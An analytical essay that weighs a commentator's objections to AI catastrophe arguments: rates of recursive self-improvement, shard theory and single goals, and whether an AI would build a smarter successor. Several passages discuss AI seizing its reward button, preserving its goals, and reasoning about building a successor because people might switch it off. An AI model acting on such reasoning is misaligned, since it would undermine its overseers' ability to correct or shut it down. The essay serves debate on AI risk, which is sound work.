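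It can still be sensible to spend money guarding against a danger before the case for it is rigorous, as people do when they buy fire insurance. A utilitarian like Gerdes should accept this in principle, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. But he distrusts percentages that don't come from a model, and he thinks the parts needed to build one are missing here.

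### How fast would a superintelligence improve?

In a long reply from about 2023 to Richard Ngo's series *AGI safety from first principles*, Gerdes starts with Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which depends on how far a mind outperforms ours. He considers a human mind uploaded to a computer and running ten times as fast as the original. Intuitively this isn't a superintelligence, but it almost certainly meets the definition, because nearly every task goes better with more time to work or practise.

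Gerdes worries that if superintelligence requires a better way of thinking and not just a faster one, there may be no better way to do many tasks. For example, the best way to find a name in an unsorted list is to check the entries one by one, which people already do. He also asks whether a superintelligence has to outperform us using the same amount of power or may use all the computers on the planet.

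But a mind could be dangerous just by being fast. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence would almost certainly kill us. A LessWrong reply, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, describes 10,000 emulations of the best researchers running at ten times human speed. They would do 100,000 years of research in a year, whether or not they counted as superintelligent.

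Gerdes also suggests that people may not be far from the mathematical limits on how efficient an algorithm can be. Unsorted lists are a poor guide to this because, unlike most interesting problems, they have no structure to exploit. Mathematics is a fairer test, and the evidence there counts against his suggestion. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. He could reply that the systems succeeded by trying far more ideas, not by thinking better. Even so, people would have been well short of what a mind can do in practice.

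His objection about speed is stronger. He says people improve themselves too, since a child today learns mathematics and ways of solving problems that no Roman child learned. If AI improves no faster than that, there is no emergency. Anyone who predicts runaway improvement has to say how long each improvement takes and how that time changes as the AI gets smarter. Gerdes imagines an AI with 100 points of intelligence that needs a week to build one with 101, which then needs two weeks to build one with 102.

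If the first step takes a week and each later step takes twice as long as the one before, the first five take 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 weeks and the sixth takes another 32, so a year yields five points. If the first step takes a week but each later step takes half as long as the one before, the sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds two weeks, however many steps there are.

| Length of step n, in weeks | Steps completed |
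|---|---|
| 2ⁿ⁻¹ (doubles each time) | 5 in a year |
| 1 (stays the same) | 52 in a year |
| 1/n | about 12,000 in ten weeks |
| 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ (halves each time) | infinitely many within two weeks |

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper published by the research organisation Forethought, gives the general rule that ability goes to infinity in a finite time exactly when the total time taken by all the steps is finite and the total ability they add is infinite. Gerdes had raised both issues, asking how the time would scale and suggesting that ability might level off. If the first step adds one point and each later step adds half as much as the one before, the AI never gains more than two points in total, no matter how quickly it works.

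Nobody expects infinitely many improvements in a finite time, because training a model or making a chip always takes some time. That isn't very reassuring, because if the nth improvement took 1/n weeks, the number would also stay finite, yet there would be about 12,000 improvements in ten weeks. If each one mattered, people would have little chance to correct anything.

Gerdes complained that the discussion was "totally missing any notion of rate". He may be right about the series he was reading, but researchers had modelled the rate long before. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff considered what would happen if AI took over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the AI researchers would then run twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year and the one after that six months. Speed would become infinite after four years. This is the halving case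 in the table.

More recent models borrow from economics. Suppose AI does all the research on making AI more efficient, and the supply of computing power stays fixed. Efficiency A then grows at the rate

dA/dt = k · A^(1 + λ − β),

where λ is smaller the more that researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, and β is larger the faster good ideas run out. If λ is greater than β, growth is faster than exponential. People can argue about the sizes of λ and β with evidence, which is what Gerdes wanted.

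These models avoid his problem of definition by measuring efficiency instead of intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concedes that researchers have no agreed measure of intelligence, and that even an agreed ranking of AI systems wouldn't tell us what numbers to give them. In chess, for example, gaining 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds against any given opponent by ten, so a program that gains 100 points every year improves steadily by its rating but exponentially by its odds. Gerdes himself says that "one more point" in his example could likewise be a large improvement or hardly any.

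### Would a trained AI have one overriding goal?

Gerdes doubts that even a fast-improving AI would pursue a single goal in every situation. His reasons come from shard theory, a proposal about how people come to want things. He read about it in *The shard theory of human values*, a 2022 LessWrong essay that he called one of the most important posts ever published there.

According to the theory, when a toddler drinks some juice and likes it, the brain strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led to the juice. At first the toddler only reaches for a cup in plain view, but later, knowing where the family keeps the juice, makes plans to get it. The resulting motive, called a shard, becomes active when juice seems within reach and otherwise does little. Other rewards, such as company or approval, produce other shards, and an adult's behavior is a compromise among many competing shards. Reward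 creates these shards, but they motivate people to seek things like juice and friends rather than reward itself. This would explain why most people don't take a drug that they know would flood them with pleasure, since taking it would conflict with motives they already have, such as caring for their children.

In the same comment, Gerdes imagines a program that excels at scheduling and conducting interviews to expose spies in an intelligence agency. He asks why it would start manipulating events in the outside world when it could simply think about them to catch more spies. People often fail to pursue even their most fervent goals outside familiar settings. He reads Bostrom as answering that creatures act more coherently as they become more capable, until one utility function describes everything they do. Gerdes accepts this for creatures that evolved, but he expects an AI trained in a narrow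 range of situations to end up with several shards and no clear direction when it faces a very different choice. He thinks this holds even if the AI's work requires accurate predictions about the rest of the world.

He also uses the theory against Yudkowsky, whose parables feature an AI that takes control of its own reward button. If training gives an AI motives about its tasks, the AI has no particular reason to want the button.

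All this depends on narrow training, but developers now train the same system to write software, search the web and do research. Training strengthens a motive only on the tasks it helps with, so a motive that helps with all of them, such as finding out how the work will be graded, gets strengthened on all of them. Companies also have a commercial reason to want AI that pursues goals across many situations, which is the first reason Grace gives for expecting such AI.

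She also mentions coherence arguments. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where they started, but poorer. An agent with conflicting shards might notice such losses and make its preferences consistent. But consistent preferences needn't be simple. An agent could consistently care about a hundred different things, including the people around it, so coherence alone doesn't produce a machine that cares only about paperclips. A mixture of motives wouldn't make an AI safe either, since people have mixed motives and some of them do terrible things.

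In a follow-up comment, also from about 2022, Gerdes made a more modest claim. Even if shard theory is completely mistaken, he wrote, it shows that we don't know enough about motives to predict confidently that an AI will have one global utility function or will subvert its reward system. This claim is easier to defend, but if we know that little, we also shouldn't predict confidently that an AI won't do either.

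### Why would an AI build something smarter than itself?

Suppose a superintelligence does have one goal that it cares about above everything else. Gerdes argues that it would then have good reason not to build a smarter AI. His argument in *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM?*, from about 2023, can be set out like this:

1. It is hard to build an AI that is smarter than you and shares your goals.
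2. The reasons for this don't depend on how intelligent you are.
3. So an AI that wanted to build a smarter AI would have the same difficulty.
4. A highly intelligent AI will almost certainly try to maximise some simple goal.
5. A smarter successor with a different goal would be a threat to that goal.
6. So a sufficiently intelligent AI will refuse to build one, and recursive self-improvement will stop.

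Gerdes borrows claims 1 and 4 from his opponents, and his argument doesn't require him to believe either. If they give up claim 4, they no longer have grounds to fear a single-minded machine. If they keep it, he says, they have to explain why the machine would take the risk.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the usual view that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any aim. But becoming smarter helps an AI achieve its aim only if the smarter version still has that aim.

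The law professor Peter Salib makes a similar argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2023), but he is more careful about timing. On the Lawfare podcast, he said the danger is somewhat lower than in the standard story if AI systems can understand the risk before they can improve themselves. Gerdes refers to a "sufficiently intelligent" AI, which leaves open what a less intelligent one might do first.

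Readers on LessWrong gave several reasons why an AI might improve itself anyway. One was that an AI would find changing itself easier than people find creating a mind from scratch. People can't fully describe their own values, let alone put them into a machine that thinks differently. An AI already has its values, and it could test changes on copies of itself and improve only the parts that don't affect what it wants. When someone else posted much the same argument as Gerdes's, a reader asked how an AI could leave its values alone without knowing where they were stored. Salib adds that an AI's goals might shift unexpectedly as it became more capable. The new version would then want to keep its new goals, so the change would be hard to undo.

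Some improvements hardly raise the problem. An AI that moves to faster computers keeps the same goals, as does the uploaded mind in Gerdes's own example. His argument therefore applies mainly to changes in how an AI thinks, but speed alone might be enough to make an AI dangerous.

Gerdes had partly expected this reply. If alignment is hard only because AI is so unlike us, he asked, wouldn't an AI that closely copied the human brain be safe? Such an AI would avoid one difficulty, but plenty of people would be dangerous with that much power.

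An AI could also improve in small steps. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* expresses the hope that people can build one trustworthy AI, which then builds a slightly more capable one, and so on, so that no system has to align one vastly smarter than itself. Critics answered that this assumes people can build the first trustworthy AI. An AI that wants to preserve its own goals doesn't have that problem, because it already has those goals.

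But small risks add up. If each step has a 99% chance of preserving the goal, a hundred steps have only a 37% chance. Scott Alexander tells a story in which someone offers Gandhi a fortune to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. Each pill would make him mind the next one a little less, even though a single pill seems harmless. A short-sighted AI might take all hundred steps, though one that looked far enough ahead might refuse the first.

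An AI that understood the danger might still gamble on building a smarter successor. Suppose it has a 5% chance of achieving its goal on its own, because people will probably switch it off. The successor would be certain to achieve its own goal, and there is a 20% chance that the two goals would be the same. Building the successor raises the first AI's chance of success from 5% to 20%, so the AI should build it. If its chance were already 60%, it should refuse. Gerdes's argument therefore works better for an AI that is already secure than for one that is still weak and under threat.

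Other readers suggested that an AI might not care whether its successors shared its goals, or might value improvement for its own sake. Gerdes replied that his opponents couldn't appeal to an AI that doesn't care, because their own argument assumes it is highly goal-directed. He answered the second suggestion by repeating his claim that an AI is very unlikely to have that particular goal. But AI companies increasingly talk about having AI design its successors, and will presumably train it to do that well. An AI could then build a better model because its developers told it to, without considering its own future.

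One reader thought AI might solve alignment much faster than people can. Gerdes answered that people who argue alignment is hard don't mention the builder's intelligence, so we should consider an AI as likely to fail as we are. That doesn't follow, because someone can argue that a maze is hard without mentioning walking speed, and a fast walker will still get out sooner. His reply is fair only to people who think alignment is close to impossible for anyone. Otherwise, a smarter builder's advantage depends on how much harder its successor is to align, which the argument from difficulty doesn't settle.

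People are the most difficult case for Gerdes. They are building smarter AI even though they can read the arguments that it may not share their goals. Some don't believe the arguments, and others expect a rival to go ahead if they stop. An AI could be in either position. As one reader pointed out, it might also be no more single-minded than we are and still be able to improve itself until it was a threat. And a powerful AI could do enormous harm without improving itself.

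### How much risk does AI add?

In an undated comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gerdes also asks for more precision in forecasts. He was replying to someone who had invited arguments about how likely AGI is to cause human extinction. Suppose there is a good chance of a nuclear war before 2070 that ruins humanity's prospects, and that by then armies rely on AGI for intelligence or to control some of their weapons. AGI would almost certainly play some part in the events leading to the war, even if the war would have happened without it. A forecaster could then blame AGI for the disaster without learning anything about its danger.

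He proposed looking instead at the ratio

P(extinction | AGI) / P(extinction),

to see how much AGI changes the risk. The idea is good but the formula isn't quite right. Suppose AGI is 95% likely, and the risk of extinction is 20% with it and 2% without it. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 2% = 19.1%, and Gerdes's ratio is only about 1.05, although AGI makes extinction ten times as likely. The overall figure already includes most of the danger from AGI, so the comparison should be between the risk with AGI and the risk without it.

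Even that can mislead if we sort possible futures by whether they contain AGI. Some futures will lack AGI because a nuclear war destroyed the laboratories, so futures without it look more dangerous than deciding not to build it would be. Gerdes had found the same ambiguity in Newcomb's problem, where the best choice depends on whether we group people by what they choose or imagine one person choosing differently. To find out how much risk AGI adds, we have to imagine the same world with and without the decision to build it.
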